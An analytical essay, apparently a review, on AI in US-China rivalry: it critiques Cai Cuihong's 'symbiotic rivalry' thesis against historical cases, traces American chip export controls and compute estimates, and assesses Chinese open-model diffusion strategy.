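Cai begins with two effects of AI. The first, "empowerment" (赋能), strengthens states in ways realists would recognise. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to analyse images, raised the number of targets identified per hour from about 30 to 80 (p. 51). Swarms of cheap drones can wear down expensive ships and air defences, which may let middle-sized powers challenge large ones. In the economy, computing power, data and algorithms become strategic resources, as oil and steel did before them. In government, AI lets officials track the economy, public opinion and disease almost in real time and act before problems grow (pp. 53–54). Cai describes this last change only as a gain and doesn't consider what happens when the data are wrong.

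The other effect is "subversion" (颠覆), which weakens the order in which those states compete. Faked videos and automated propaganda can damage a country without armed force, which blurs the line between war and peace (pp. 54–55). Companies become more like political actors, and Cai's example is Palantir's contract with the US Army, worth up to ten billion dollars (p. 56). Rivalry also shifts from territory and fleets towards technical standards and rules, because a country that writes the rules can exclude others from the most valuable parts of an industry (pp. 56–57).

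Cai argues that empowerment produces a contest between China and the United States over technology, institutions and what people believe (pp. 57–63). Cai quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress set up to recommend AI policy, as evidence that these three now form a single struggle (p. 63). The quoted passage concerns technology strategy and does not deal with rules or beliefs. It shows that some influential Americans saw AI as a race they had to win, but not that the three contests have become one.

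### How AI tightens the trap

Cai argues that AI improves exponentially and that progress in one general system spreads quickly to weapons, finance, medicine and logistics. A change in relative strength that once took decades might therefore take a few years (p. 68). The ruling power then wants to slow its rival down, and the rival hurries for fear of being shut out. Cai also says that a leader's advantages in chips, data and models reinforce each other. The two claims are in tension, because if the leader's advantage keeps growing, the challenger may never catch up, and the United States then has less reason to fear a power transition.

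Governments can't see how good a rival's AI models are, what data went into them or what armed forces might do with them (pp. 68–69). Cai distinguishes three levels of opacity: a user may not know how a system behaves, an analyst may be unable to work out its internal mechanism, or the mechanism may be impossible to analyse even in theory. She contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which satellites and inspectors can count. The contrast is fair for the later Cold War but not for its beginning. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, and satellite photographs later showed that it was behind. This supports Cai's argument, because it shows how easily a government can exaggerate what it can't see.

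She supports the point by saying that RAND found the military potential of large models very hard to quantify, and much more complicated to assess than nuclear weapons (p. 69). She cites no RAND publication for this, and the nearest footnote refers to an article about AI and phishing. The claim is plausible, but it has no more authority than Cai's own opinion.

Cai argues that each side fears its window of opportunity is closing (p. 70). Americans worry that China will soon catch up, while the Chinese worry that export controls will lock them permanently into second place. Both may then take aggressive steps that they regard as defensive. Cai attributes the view that America could lose its lead within a few years to the "US National Security Council", but her footnote cites the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The commission could only make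 recommendations, whereas the council is the White House body that coordinates the president's policy. The commission published its report in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

Better evidence comes from exercises RAND ran on how Washington should respond to AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, reported that participants who thought AGI would reward whoever got it first recommended more aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. The belief changed their advice in the exercises, though a real crisis could differ. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise treat the expectation of a lasting first-mover advantage as what drives an all-out race.

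Commercial AI is hard to tell from military AI, and this worsens the security dilemma because software that reads medical scans can be adapted for targeting with little modification (pp. 70–71). Cyberattacks and propaganda can also cripple an opponent's communications before any fighting starts. A government that waits may lose its ability to respond, and Cai concludes that AI makes it riskier not to attack.

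Cai credits RAND with a name for this, "AI-enabled first-move instability" (p. 71), citing Senate testimony by Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). The Washington Times (2025) quotes Mitre's warning that AGI might bring "a significant first-mover advantage" through a "wonder weapon", such as an exceptional ability to break through an enemy's cyberdefences. According to NSI's summary of Mitre's views (2025), which has the same title as the testimony, the rush for that advantage raises the risk of instability and miscalculation. RAND's warning is related to Cai's, but it concerns AGI, which Mitre says does not exist yet, and largely the reward for developing a weapon first. Cai is writing about tools that states already have and the reward for attacking first.

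### How AI loosens it

Cai argues that the AI industry links the two economies too closely for either to break away without hurting itself. China is the chip industry's largest market, and it also refines rare earths and packages and tests chips (p. 72). She calls the effect of a rupture "structural mutual harm" (结构性互害). Leaders have to take this harm into account when they consider war, which raises the threshold for starting one.

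She again relies on the NSCAI, this time for evidence that Washington recognised the mutual dependence and took it into account (p. 64). In the passage she translates, the commission warns that a complete break would deprive American universities of talent and American firms of customers. But it also recommends a targeted break in key sectors, which is close to what Washington has done with its chip controls. The advice is therefore at least as useful for understanding how states cut such ties as for understanding why they keep them.

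**Shared risks.** Cai argues that no country can protect itself alone from runaway AI systems, contaminated training data or faked videos that cross borders (p. 73). She cites the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which China, the United States and other governments acknowledged the dangers of the most advanced AI. She adds that safety work differs from an ordinary arms build-up because a country that makes its models more transparent and easier to control gives its rival less reason to panic. This is true of some safety work, but a military system that its operators can reliably control is also a better weapon, and publishing its faults can help an enemy exploit them.

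**Technical communities.** Researchers read each other's papers, use the same tests and build on each other's open models (pp. 74–75). This gives each country a clearer picture of what the other can do, and gives engineers a common language that politicians lack. Cai admits that nationalism can split these communities (p. 67). She cites only the NSCAI's final report for her claim that they have kept cooperating despite worsening politics (p. 66), and that report cannot show what happened after 2021. Her argument is also weaker because scientists publish a great deal about models for general use but very little about the military systems that generals worry about most.

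Cai divides AI into three layers (chips and data centres, models, and applications) and argues that no country or company dominates all of them (p. 75). Countries also compete over ethics, culture and rules as well as weapons, which spreads the tension across more areas. Companies such as Meta and TikTok have influence that governments don't fully control (p. 76). With no single prize to seize, a showdown between two states makes less sense. But TikTok is a poor example, because an American law forced its Chinese owner to give up majority control of the US business. A state can also frighten its rival without leading in every layer.

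Cai calls the outcome 共生性竞争, translated as "Symbiotic Rivalry" in the article's text and "symbiotic competition" in its English abstract. In her account, the rivals compete inside an ecosystem they both need, and the need to keep it stable limits how far the competition can go (p. 77). She notes that *The Economist* had used a similar phrase about financial relations between China and the United States in a review of a book by Niall Ferguson.

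### Economic ties in 1914 and 1941

The outbreak of war in 1914 is the obvious test of the first of Cai's restraints. Britain and Germany were important trading partners, and Germany was Russia's largest. Norman Angell, an English journalist, had become famous for arguing that conquest was no longer profitable when economies were so connected. He was right about the economic cost, but the governments went to war anyway.

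The reasons resemble the dangers Cai lists. According to the Belfer Center, German leaders expected the Russian army to outnumber theirs by three to one by 1917. French money had also paid for railways that would let Russia mobilise in two weeks, when the German war plan assumed six. Many in Berlin concluded that if war was coming, it had better come soon. Trade does little to restrain people who think they are choosing between a war now and a worse one later, because they expect to lose the trade either way.

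In 1941 economic dependence helped cause a war. Japan imported nearly all its oil, rubber and scrap iron, much of it from the United States. When Franklin Roosevelt cut off the oil in August, Japanese leaders decided to seize new supplies in Southeast Asia and to attack the American fleet that stood in their way. Chan mentions estimates that the United States was then eight or nine times stronger than Japan, so the two were far from equal. Cai could fairly answer that Japan depended on the United States far more than the United States depended on Japan, while China and the United States can each hurt the other. She does not compare her theory with either war.

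The strongest historical support for Cai's argument is Germany since 1990. German leaders deliberately tied their economy to those of their former enemies, and Europe stayed at peace. But the Belfer Center gives more weight to Germany's decision not to rebuild its military power, and also credits the American forces that guaranteed everyone's security. Neither condition applies to China and the United States.

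Cai's argument leaves out the risk of a war over Taiwan, which she mentions only as a place that makes chips. Chan compares Taiwan to Serbia in 1914 because it is a smaller partner whose quarrel could draw in a great power. The chip factories central to Cai's argument about economic restraint are on the territory the United States and China are most likely to fight over. This could make both countries more careful, since a war would probably stop production, but it could also give each another reason to keep the island out of the other's control.

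### Shared danger without cooperation

Two governments can both want to avoid a shared danger and still fail to cooperate. A RAND newsletter compared the race to AGI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. RAND suggested that Washington and Beijing might both race for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive lead. It suggested that they might also decide that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first, which would make cooperation possible.

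In the Cold War, shared risk led to cooperation, but only slowly and after a crisis. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and both sides soon had good reason to fear a nuclear war. They agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to one. The first treaty limiting their strategic weapons came in 1972, 23 years after the Soviet test. States may not have that much time with AI if Cai is right about how quickly it shifts power.

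Cai sees much of this herself. She describes a spiral in which American export controls push China towards self-reliance, which makes Washington more anxious (p. 66). In the interview with Wu she went further, saying that when data flows and semiconductors are at stake, "the desire for international alignment vanishes". Yet semiconductors are the main link in the economic restraint she describes. The Bletchley Declaration is weak evidence against her remark about alignment, since it bound nobody to act and shows only that the two governments could sign the same description of a danger.

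### Weighing the mechanisms

Cai gives no way to add up her eight mechanisms. She never says how much a shared supply chain reduces the danger of war, or how much dual use increases it, so her conclusion that AI weakens the trap rests on judgement. Some features of AI even appear on both sides of the account:

| Feature | Why it tightens the trap | Why it loosens the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden changes in national strength | Both sides fear that time is running out (p. 68) | The trap assumes a slow, steady transfer of power (p. 72) |
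| Open models | Anyone can quickly turn them into weapons (p. 71) | They weaken monopolies and blockades (p. 74) |
| Reliance on foreign chips | China feels that its rival has it by the throat (p. 58) | A break would hurt both countries (pp. 72–73) |

The top row is the most damaging to Cai's argument. If power shifts faster than the theory assumes, the theory needs changing, but that doesn't make the world safer. A sudden change gives leaders less time to adjust and more reason to panic. For open models and chips, both effects may well be real, in which case what matters is which is larger in a given crisis.

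Her advice that China should strengthen its own technology (p. 77) is sensible for a country facing export controls, but every step towards self-reliance weakens the economic tie that is supposed to keep the peace. The financial tie described in Ferguson's book has also weakened, as China has roughly halved its holdings of American government debt since they peaked in 2013.

Cai's argument is also hard to test. She denies only that war is inevitable, so a war would not refute her. If peace continues, nuclear weapons alone could explain it. Almost any mixture of sanctions and summits would count as symbiotic competition.

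A defender of Cai could answer that she claims only that mutual reliance limits how far a rivalry goes, not that it prevents every war. Recent events offer some support. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Three weeks later, after each side had shown that it could hurt the other, the two governments agreed to suspend several of their newest restrictions for a year. Today's ties also differ from those of 1914, when Germany could lose British customers and still make its own guns. No country can yet make the most advanced chips alone.

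The truce is good evidence for a smaller claim, that mutual harm limited a trade war when neither government was close to a military attack. It doesn't show that the same restraint would hold if leaders in Washington or Beijing believed they were a year from permanent defeat, which is the situation Allison's theory addresses.

The smaller claim can at least be tested. If economic ties restrain the two governments, disputes should stop sooner in industries where both sides would suffer than in those where only one would. If shared risk works as Cai says, channels for reporting AI accidents should stay open during a military crisis, when they are most useful and hardest to justify at home. If the two countries separate their chip industries over the next decade without becoming more likely to fight, the supply chain was probably not what kept the peace.

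## American chip controls and computing power as state power

Advanced chips are the most important of the economic ties in Cai Cuihong's argument, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The policy treats computing power as a source of national strength. A country with more of it can train larger models and run more copies of them at once, for work such as writing software or planning military supply. Chips are also easier to control than the other ingredients of AI because they are physical goods, whereas researchers publish their methods and engineers change employers.

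### Who makes an AI chip

An AI chip does its arithmetic on a piece of silicon called the logic die. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the logic die, supplies data fast enough to keep it working. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the leading AI chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies, and most of the memory comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung.

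TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Netherlands has never let it ship one to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and expose each layer several times, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects the controls to keep SMIC at roughly the "5-nanometre" level until at least the end of the decade. TSMC reached that level in 2020, and its current process fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's best.

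Most of these companies are not American. The United States controls their exports through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods that foreign factories make with American software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American machines, so the rule covers TSMC and Samsung as well as Nvidia. In 2020 the United States used it to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese company whose chips are now the main Chinese competitors to Nvidia's.

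### Weaponized interdependence

The best-known recent theory of economic coercion, Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), explains this kind of power starting from the shape of economic networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, so a few nodes grow into hubs (pp. 50–51). Companies build these hubs to save money, without foreign policy in mind, and governments later discover that they can use them against other states (p. 54).

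They can do this in two ways. The chokepoint effect is a government's ability to cut others off from the hub. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate, is its ability to see what passes through the hub (pp. 55–56). Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let the government give the companies orders (pp. 45–46). SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international transfers, gave the United States and its European allies both powers. On the internet, Washington could make American companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for ordering them to cut another country off.

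The theory contradicts Keohane and Nye, who expected networks to have several hubs and expected imbalances to shrink over time (p. 48). Farrell and Newman think hubs reinforce themselves in the short and medium term, though they accept that a network may change in the long run (p. 49).

Their article deals with banking and the internet and hardly mentions chips. The chokepoint effect applies to chips too, since the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse an export licence, but it works more slowly than in banking. A bank can lose access to SWIFT in a day, while chips already sold keep working for years after the seller's government bans further exports. Buyers who see a ban coming can also stockpile. Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign silicon and memory in 2024 and 2025.

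The panopticon effect has been weak because the sale of an Nvidia chip doesn't show Washington how the buyer uses it. When a Chinese company instead rents chips over the internet, they stay in someone else's data centre, and the operator can see who the customer is and end the contract. The United States had largely left this means of watching its rival unused. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, written before the November 2026 rule, found that no limit applied to such customers and that cloud companies published no figures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that Washington needed a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like banks' identity checks, to learn how China uses rented computing power.

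### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The first controls covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on calculating speed and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbours, as well as the machines for making such chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best products but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the second limit, which banned both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has plenty of fast memory, making it good at running finished models. In December 2024 Washington restricted such memory too.

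In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a framework that capped exports of computing power to most of the world. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, and Nvidia's revenue from the chip fell by 4 billion dollars in a single quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The administration rescinded the Biden framework in May and allowed H20 sales again in July. At the end of July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely, and they later discouraged companies from buying it. In August it emerged that Nvidia would pay the American government 15% of the proceeds from H20 sales. In December, Trump approved sales of the much faster H200 to China in return for 25%.

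Approval did not bring Nvidia the sales it had hoped for. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even where licences existed.

The latest rule covers rented chips and took effect on 19 November 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre anywhere now needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. A Chinese company can no longer avoid the licence requirement by renting through a subsidiary in another country. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. The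 chips that the BIS (2026) press release calls "super intelligence" chips are the same ones that run today's general AI.

In early December 2026 Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. A year earlier it had left out a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones.

These reversals show that the controls have served two purposes, denial and bargaining. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines its subject as the use of a position in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage". The 2022 controls don't fit that definition well, because Washington offered China no way to have them lifted. They were meant to keep China's computing power low for as long as possible. In July 2025, however, American officials bargained by linking the return of the H20 to Chinese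 exports of rare earth magnets. The two purposes conflict because a government can't permanently deny its rival chips and also offer them in trade.

### How much computing power each country has

The shares that Cai Cuihong quotes, 74% for the United States and 14% for China, come from the Federal Reserve note *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), which puts the European Union at 4.8%. They cover only the AI supercomputers that researchers at Epoch AI had identified by July 2025, an estimated 10–20% of the world total. Haag calls the Chinese data unreliable because China largely hides both its own construction and its ways around the controls, and says that smuggling may make the estimate too low. The figures of about 70% and 15% in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) also come from Epoch AI, so they are not independent confirmation.

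China publishes its own total for computing power, which Tao reports as 788 exaflops in June 2025. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The total equals roughly 800,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit. For comparison, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026.

A different method is to look at the buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI:

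1. They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on each building. Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw.
2. They checked which buildings were running. Water vapour above a cooling tower was one clue, and coloured ghost images of moving fans were another.
3. They used Huawei's sales, with a four-month delay for installation, to estimate which chips were inside. This gave about 105,000 of the Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B.
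4. They converted the chips into H100s, counting each 910C as 0.76.

The estimate for Horinger was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide because the method does not observe the chips directly. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about fourteen times the central estimate and about eight times the top of the range. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when two more buildings should be running.

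The size of the American lead depends heavily on how it is measured. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and found a much smaller gap in electrical capacity.

| Measure | Date | United States to China | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers (Haag) | July 2025 | About 5 to 1 | Most of the world's capacity |
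| Electrical capacity of all data centres (Everlyn and colleagues) | End of 2026 | About 2.3 to 1 | The quality of the chips and whether they run AI |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger (Cottier and Bye) | November 2026 | About 14 to 1 | Everything outside these two sites |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's yearly output (Epoch AI) | 2026 | About 25 to 1 | Other chip makers, and imported, smuggled and rented chips |

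China's greatest strength is electricity. It had about 3,200 gigawatts of generating capacity against 1,293 in the United States, and in 2024 it added more than fifteen times as much as the United States did, according to Haag. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes China's power construction as a way to narrow the gap. Chinese companies can use the electricity to run larger numbers of less efficient chips, but only if someone can supply those chips.

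Suppose the American and Chinese shares of 74 and 14 are right, and that American capacity grows 2.5-fold a year while Chinese capacity grows 3.5-fold. The two would be equal after *t* years, when 74 × 2.5^*t* = 14 × 3.5^*t*, so *t* = ln(74/14) ÷ ln(3.5/2.5), or about 4.9 years. Chinese capacity would therefore match American capacity in mid-2030.

The time to parity depends heavily on the assumed growth rates and starting figures. If Chinese capacity grows threefold a year, parity takes about nine years. If hidden Chinese data centres double China's starting figure, parity takes under three years at the original rates. The 3.5-fold rate also looks generous. Hart reports an official Chinese target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030. If that target counts capacity in the same way as the 2025 figure of 788 exaflops, it implies growth of only about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate the American lead would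 grow from 5 to 1 to almost 50 to 1 in five years, though companies may well beat the target.

Even so, China's best models are only months behind America's, with perhaps a fifth of the computing power. Efficient engineering, rented American chips and training on American models' outputs explain part of this. Computing power may matter more once the models exist, because if two countries have equally good models, the one that can run five times as many copies is stronger.

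### How Chinese scholars interpret the controls

Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University in Shanghai argue in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (2025) that the purpose of the controls has changed. In their account, China came close enough to worry Washington, which was no longer satisfied with "continuing to lead" and began trying to "lock in the gap" (锁死差距, p. 21). The "small yard, high fence" then grew into a "large yard with deep walls" (大院深墙) that encloses companies, finance, computing power and people.

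They read even the relaxation of July 2025 as part of this strategy. They argue that selling the H20 and taking 15% of the revenue let Washington put pressure on Huawei and other Chinese chip makers in their home market while collecting money and tracking the chips (p. 22). There is good evidence for the claim about Chinese chip makers. That same month the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

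The argument about changing aims has a problem with dates. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". If Washington decided to lock in the gap, it did so more than two years before Trump returned to office. The approval of the H200, two months after the article appeared, also fits badly with its description of a move to "full blockade" (全面封锁), although the rule of November 2026 fits it much better.

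Some of their factual claims also need checking. They say that in March 2025 the Commerce Department brought cloud computing, model weights and even research papers under its licensing controls (p. 22), but they cite no source. They may be confusing this with Biden's January framework, which did cover the weights of some models. They also attribute a February 2024 procurement rule to the Trump administration (p. 19), but Biden was president then.

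Their account of China's response is more reliable. They describe a state fund for Chinese models and chips, an alliance of chip and model companies to agree on common standards, and a reliance on open models, which need no export licence (pp. 22–23). They also mention cooperation on data centres with Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Thirteen months later the United States required licences for chips going to Singapore and Malaysia.

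Yang Miaoxin, Zhang Shenglan and Li Qing (2024), in a study from Guangdong University of Foreign Studies on AI and the security of global supply chains (*大国博弈背景下人工智能对全球产业链安全的影响与治理*), describe a "computing power monopoly" (算力垄断) with three effects (pp. 102–104). It leaves other countries short of computing power, makes their industries depend on foreign technology, and gives the monopolist a way to shut them out of markets. This is close to the chokepoint effect, but Farrell and Newman explain the hubs mainly by companies' search for efficiency, whereas Yang and colleagues put more weight on rich countries accumulating and controlling computing power.

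Their main statistic is not believable. They say that China is short of about 120 million servers a year (p. 102), and they credit the figure to the data company IHS Markit without naming a publication. A table in Haag counts about 21 million servers installed in China and 33 million in the United States, so the supposed annual shortage is more than twice the two countries' combined stock.

They predicted that frightened governments would build their own computing systems, causing duplication and overcapacity (p. 103). Haag cites Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle, partly because local officials and property investors had put up data centres unsuited to the work. Everlyn and colleagues call the idea that China's data centres are empty a lazy assumption, so the glut may have been temporary or local.

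### Do the controls slow China or speed up substitution?

People who think the controls have failed often cite DeepSeek. Lu and Cai Yue say that its R1 model came close to Western systems with a twentieth of the computing power used to train GPT-4 (p. 21). But DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the first controls. Its success shows that good engineers can do a great deal with limited hardware, but not that they could have done it with Chinese hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent faults and gone back to Nvidia.

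Since then Chinese chips have become much more useful. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says they already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. In December 2026 DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling a substantial part of the live traffic for one of its models. Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of the 950DT version at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia.

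That plan shows both progress and shortage. A 950DT does about half the arithmetic of an H100, so 160,000 of them would equal about 80,000 H100s, or another Horinger. They would also use up half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home.

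American controls explain only part of this effort. China set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and has wanted to replace foreign chips ever since. The controls changed the behaviour of private companies, which had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips while they could buy Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips whenever they can get them. Programmers use Nvidia's software, CUDA, partly because other programmers do, which makes it a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense. A ban forces Chinese engineers to fix the alternative, and their improvements will remain if the ban ends.

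A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but the bans on lithography machines and memory limit how many it can serve. So far the limits on supply have had a much stronger effect. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will nearly double its output in 2026, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million, and still produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power. Memory is the main bottleneck. Even if smugglers brought in ten times China's entire domestic supply of memory, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

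This matters for whether Washington should sell the H200 to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. The same article says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This contradicts Epoch AI's figures, which imply that about a thirteenfold increase would be enough to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

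The argument for selling H200s to China is that each one replaces a Huawei sale, as Lutnick hoped and Lu and Cai Yue feared. This argument is weak while Huawei sells every chip it makes, because imports then mostly add to China's total chip supply and Huawei loses few customers. It would be stronger if Huawei solved its memory problem and had chips to spare.

The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to judge than their effect on Chinese chip production, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead at nine months in late November, up from three to six months. This is one commentator's estimate, and the rule on rented chips can't have caused the change because it was then only ten days old.

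The next two years should give clearer evidence of whether China can replace foreign chips and components with its own. Many of the logic dies in Huawei's 910C reportedly came from TSMC, and its memory came from the South Korean companies. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of these parts to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has to use only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. A much higher figure would mean either that large-scale smuggling has continued or that Chinese memory makers have caught up faster than outsiders expected.

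## China's open models and the contest to spread AI

A shortage of chips limits how many customers a Chinese company can serve from its own data centres, but any number of people can still download its models and run them elsewhere. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, while most leading American developers keep theirs closed and sell access. Some Chinese scholars think that openness could win over the rest of the world. How much this would help China depends on what a country gains when foreigners use its technology.

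### Di Dongsheng's proposal

In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Di Dongsheng compared American AI companies to Daoists seeking immortality, because they spend enormous sums on general models in the hope of a sudden breakthrough. Di prefers the Chinese approach called "AI plus", which improves mines, ports and hospitals one task at a time. Di is deputy dean of Renmin University's School of International Studies and has frequent contact with officials, including those at the state planning commission.

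Some Chinese companies build general models too, but they give them away. Di argues that this frustrates American hopes of a monopoly and draws other countries to China's side. He likens it to 农村包围城市, "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao Zedong's civil war strategy of building strength in rural areas before attacking the centre. The countryside here is the six billion people who live outside China and the United States. The plan has three steps:

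1. China uses subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get countries to adopt its AI, at a loss if necessary. Di's list includes driverless cars, household robots, teaching and surgical systems, and even military systems.
2. The new users supply data and revenue.
3. Chinese developers use both to improve their products faster than the Americans can.

Di calls the first step 跑马圈地, a land grab, and expects it to bring a "price revolution" like the one Chinese factories brought to manufactured goods.

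The second step is the weak one, because someone who downloads a model and runs it privately sends the developer neither data nor money, the two things Di considers decisive. A Chinese company gets them only if customers use its app, rent its servers or buy a machine with the model inside. Di does recommend selling complete systems alongside the free models, so the plan could still work, but the free models don't themselves bring in the data and money it needs.

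Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, doubts that Chinese AI companies will have the money to keep competing. She argues in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from the Slovak institute CEIAS, that nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone may copy, and that fierce competition at home reduces Chinese companies' profits further. The state could cover their losses, but it would then be paying indefinitely for other countries' AI.

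Commercial pressure may already be changing the policy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion whose participants thought Chinese companies were becoming less consistently open and releasing models in stages. Di had written that Chinese companies "uniformly" chose open source. He also attributed DeepSeek's success to an innate Chinese talent for mathematics, but his only evidence was photographs of Olympiad winners and research teams.

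### Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory

The best-known theory in favour of spreading technology comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies and go to the country that uses them most widely. An older view holds that countries rise by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to companies in many American industries adopting new machine tools, and to American colleges training large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them.

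*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) explains why this takes so long. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has many different uses and depends on changes in other technologies. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

Ding and Dafoe find the same pattern in armed forces. In 1904, Russia became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in battle, but its electrical industry was too weak to support much more. Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe were responding to scholars who expected such technologies to spread quickly to weaker countries and narrow the military gap.

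This supports the "AI plus" half of Di's argument, since a country that puts AI into its mines and hospitals should become more productive. It gives much less support to the encirclement plan. Ding's theory is about how technology spreads within a country, and when a hospital in Kenya adopts a Chinese model, most of the benefit goes to Kenya. American companies can download the same models. On Ding's theory, the United States could gain more from China's open models than China does, even if it published none of its own, provided its companies put them to use faster. Ding argued in 2023 that China was much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them.

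The theory also suggests that free models will do less for poor countries than Di implies. In Fudan University's *Prof. YAO Xu on Global AI Dynamics and China’s Strategic Position* (2025), Yao Xu, a researcher there, lists computing power, algorithms, data and talent as the requirements for an AI industry. Few countries outside China, the United States and Europe have all four. An open model supplies the algorithms, but a government must still find the chips, data and engineers. Yao still thinks that efficient open models such as DeepSeek's give developing countries new possibilities, because these models need less computing power.

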